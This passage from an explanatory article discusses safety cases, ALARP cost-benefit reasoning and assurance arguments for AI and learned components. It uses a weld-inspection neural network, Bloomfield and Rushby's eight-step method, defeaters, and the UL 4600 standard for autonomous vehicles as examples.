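The result also depends on the assumption that the inspector is perfect, which Di Francesco and colleagues call unrealistic and chose as the hardest benchmark for the network. If inspectors overlooked 5% of every kind of defect, the network alone would be the cheapest approach unless more than 98% of welds were sound. The hybrid would do worse because both the network and the inspector would have to recognise a crack before anyone repaired it.

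A fixed target would not account for how well inspectors already perform. If a regulator allowed one missed crack in 1,000, the network, with its estimated miss rate of 4.4%, would not meet the target even on a site where inspectors miss 5%. Under ALARP, the company can compare the network with the practice it replaces, much as Waymo compares its cars with human drivers. It can also ask whether spending the same money on better inspection, such as a second reader, would prevent more failures.

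The results are less uniform, however. On a site where 93% of welds are sound, an assessor who sets D at 2 would accept the hybrid, but one who sets it at 3 would reject it. Doubling the estimated cost of a failure matters just as much, moving the threshold from 84.5% to 92%. Building codes, whose targets also come partly from balancing cost against risk, avoid this variation by setting one target for each class of structures.

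For some systems, nobody can put a credible figure on the harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe would make the severity of an AI system's failure appear infinite. The paper suggests that ALARP eases this problem, because a risk owner may deploy a system when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so ALARP can help only after somebody has estimated a finite harm or decided to judge the risk another way.

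### What a safety case has to contain

A cost comparison is only as good as the list of failures and the test data behind it. A safety case, which some industries call an assurance case, sets out the reasons for trusting both. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe the work behind one in eight steps, based on traditional critical systems such as aircraft flight control:

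1. Describe the environment in which the system will work.
2. State what the system must do.
3. Look for hazards, the circumstances that could lead to harm.
4. Write safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates and layers of protection.
5. Check that these requirements deal with all the hazards.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the specification and the finished system meet the safety requirements.
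8. Assemble the assurance case.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure in step 7, and all such accidents trace to step 5 and the steps that feed into it. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the safety analysis had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow. Developers of learned components face this problem too. Because nobody knows in detail how these components work, their developers also face added difficulties in steps 6 and 7, a problem the aircraft industry had largely solved.

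Bloomfield and Rushby expect AI assurance to go wrong by addressing the wrong risks, using inadequate techniques, or failing to explain its claims to the public. It can address the wrong risks when developers concentrate on extreme scenarios and overlook small harms that become intolerable when millions of people use a system. Bloomfield and Rushby also criticise studying the algorithm alone, because hazards arise from the setting in which people use it. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies whole aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular aircraft.

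Their concern about techniques applies most directly to learned components. Random tests, robustness checks and attempts to provoke errors give very little confidence in these components, so they recommend adding a thoroughly verified monitor or a second component of a different design. A monitor can improve both safety and confidence, while a second component adds less confidence because both components may fail together.

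### Confidence in the argument

A safety case should establish both how safe the system is and how much confidence the argument deserves. Bloomfield and Rushby interpret 95% confidence as an expectation of being wrong one time in twenty. To see what this doubt can do, suppose a safety case concludes that a component fails once in 10,000 demands. If the argument is wrong, the component fails once in 100 demands. With 95% confidence in the argument, the expected failure probability is

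0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

or six times the claimed figure. Making the component ten times better, if the argument is right, reduces the total only to about 0.0005. Raising confidence in the argument to 99% reduces it to 0.0002. The developer should therefore spend the next pound on checking the argument instead of improving the component.

Evidence adds confidence in a claim only if it would be unlikely if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby measure this with the ratio of the evidence's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. The weld network labeled none of the 60 welds with lack of penetration as sound. The probability of this result is 94% if the true miss rate is 1 in 1,000 and 55% if it is 1 in 100, so the ratio is only 1.7. With 300 such welds and no misses, the ratio would be about 15.

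The test showed that the network recognised most defects in one research collection, but an assessor also wants to know whether it will recognise them on a particular site, with that site's steel, joints and X-ray equipment. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to justify explicitly each step from what a test measures to what an assessor wants to know, and they say that AI evaluation still lacks the theories to do so.

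### Searching for reasons to doubt

The main objection to safety cases is that a developer can build an argument to reach the conclusion it wants. The developer wants approval, chooses much of the evidence and usually knows the system better than the reviewer does. A long, orderly document can make a weak argument look strong. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that complacency and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, are the main hazards in assurance.

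Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy is to search for defeaters, which are reasons why part of the argument could be false. A reviewer can attach a defeater to any claim, piece of evidence or step in the reasoning. The developer must then refute it with further argument and evidence, or openly accept it as a residual risk. Bloomfield and Rushby keep refuted defeaters in the file so later reviewers can see which doubts others have already considered. They also recommend counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe.

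Falsified radiographs would be a good defeater for the weld network. HSE's 2024 safety alert *Radiograph duplication and falsification* describes the construction of a large steam boiler with hundreds of internal tube welds. An inspector noticed duplicate films, and an investigation then uncovered large-scale falsification. A network that classifies each image separately would accept every copy of a good weld's radiograph, so replacing the inspector could remove the person who notices the fraud. The cost table has no entry for this. Once a reviewer has raised the problem, the developer can add a program that compares images to find duplicates.

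This reply answers only part of the objection. Reviewers need enough independence to press an unwelcome doubt and enough knowledge to think of it. Bloomfield and Rushby want an argument so complete that nobody can think of new information that would change the judgement, but the designers of the Tacoma Narrows bridge did not think of flutter as a danger. For a learned component, one defeater will nearly always remain, the possibility that it makes serious errors on inputs nobody has tried. Bloomfield and Rushby would tolerate only negligible residual risks, but an assessor who cannot estimate how often such inputs occur has no firm basis for calling this risk negligible.

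### UL 4600 and autonomous vehicles

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, centres its evaluation on the safety case. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, report that it requires an assurance case for the system's whole life cycle. The argument for a driverless car therefore has to remain valid after the car enters service. If the company updates the software or starts a service in a snowy city, it has to check which claims still hold and replace the evidence for those that do not. In a recommended practice, the classification society DNV similarly asks developers of AI-enabled systems for an argument made up of claims and supporting evidence.

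A safety case can also include requirements that a single total of expected harm would not capture. Koopman and Widen, whose work McGeorge and Glomsrud discuss, define the safety of autonomous systems as meeting a set of constraints instead of minimising total risk. One constraint is usually that the developer has reduced risk sufficiently in the traditional sense, while others can cover legal, ethical and social issues. Suppose a software update would reduce the deaths a fleet causes from ten a year to eight, but increase deaths among cyclists from one to three. Minimising total expected harm would favour the update, but a constraint against increasing the danger to any group of road users would block it until the developer had corrected the car's behaviour around cyclists.
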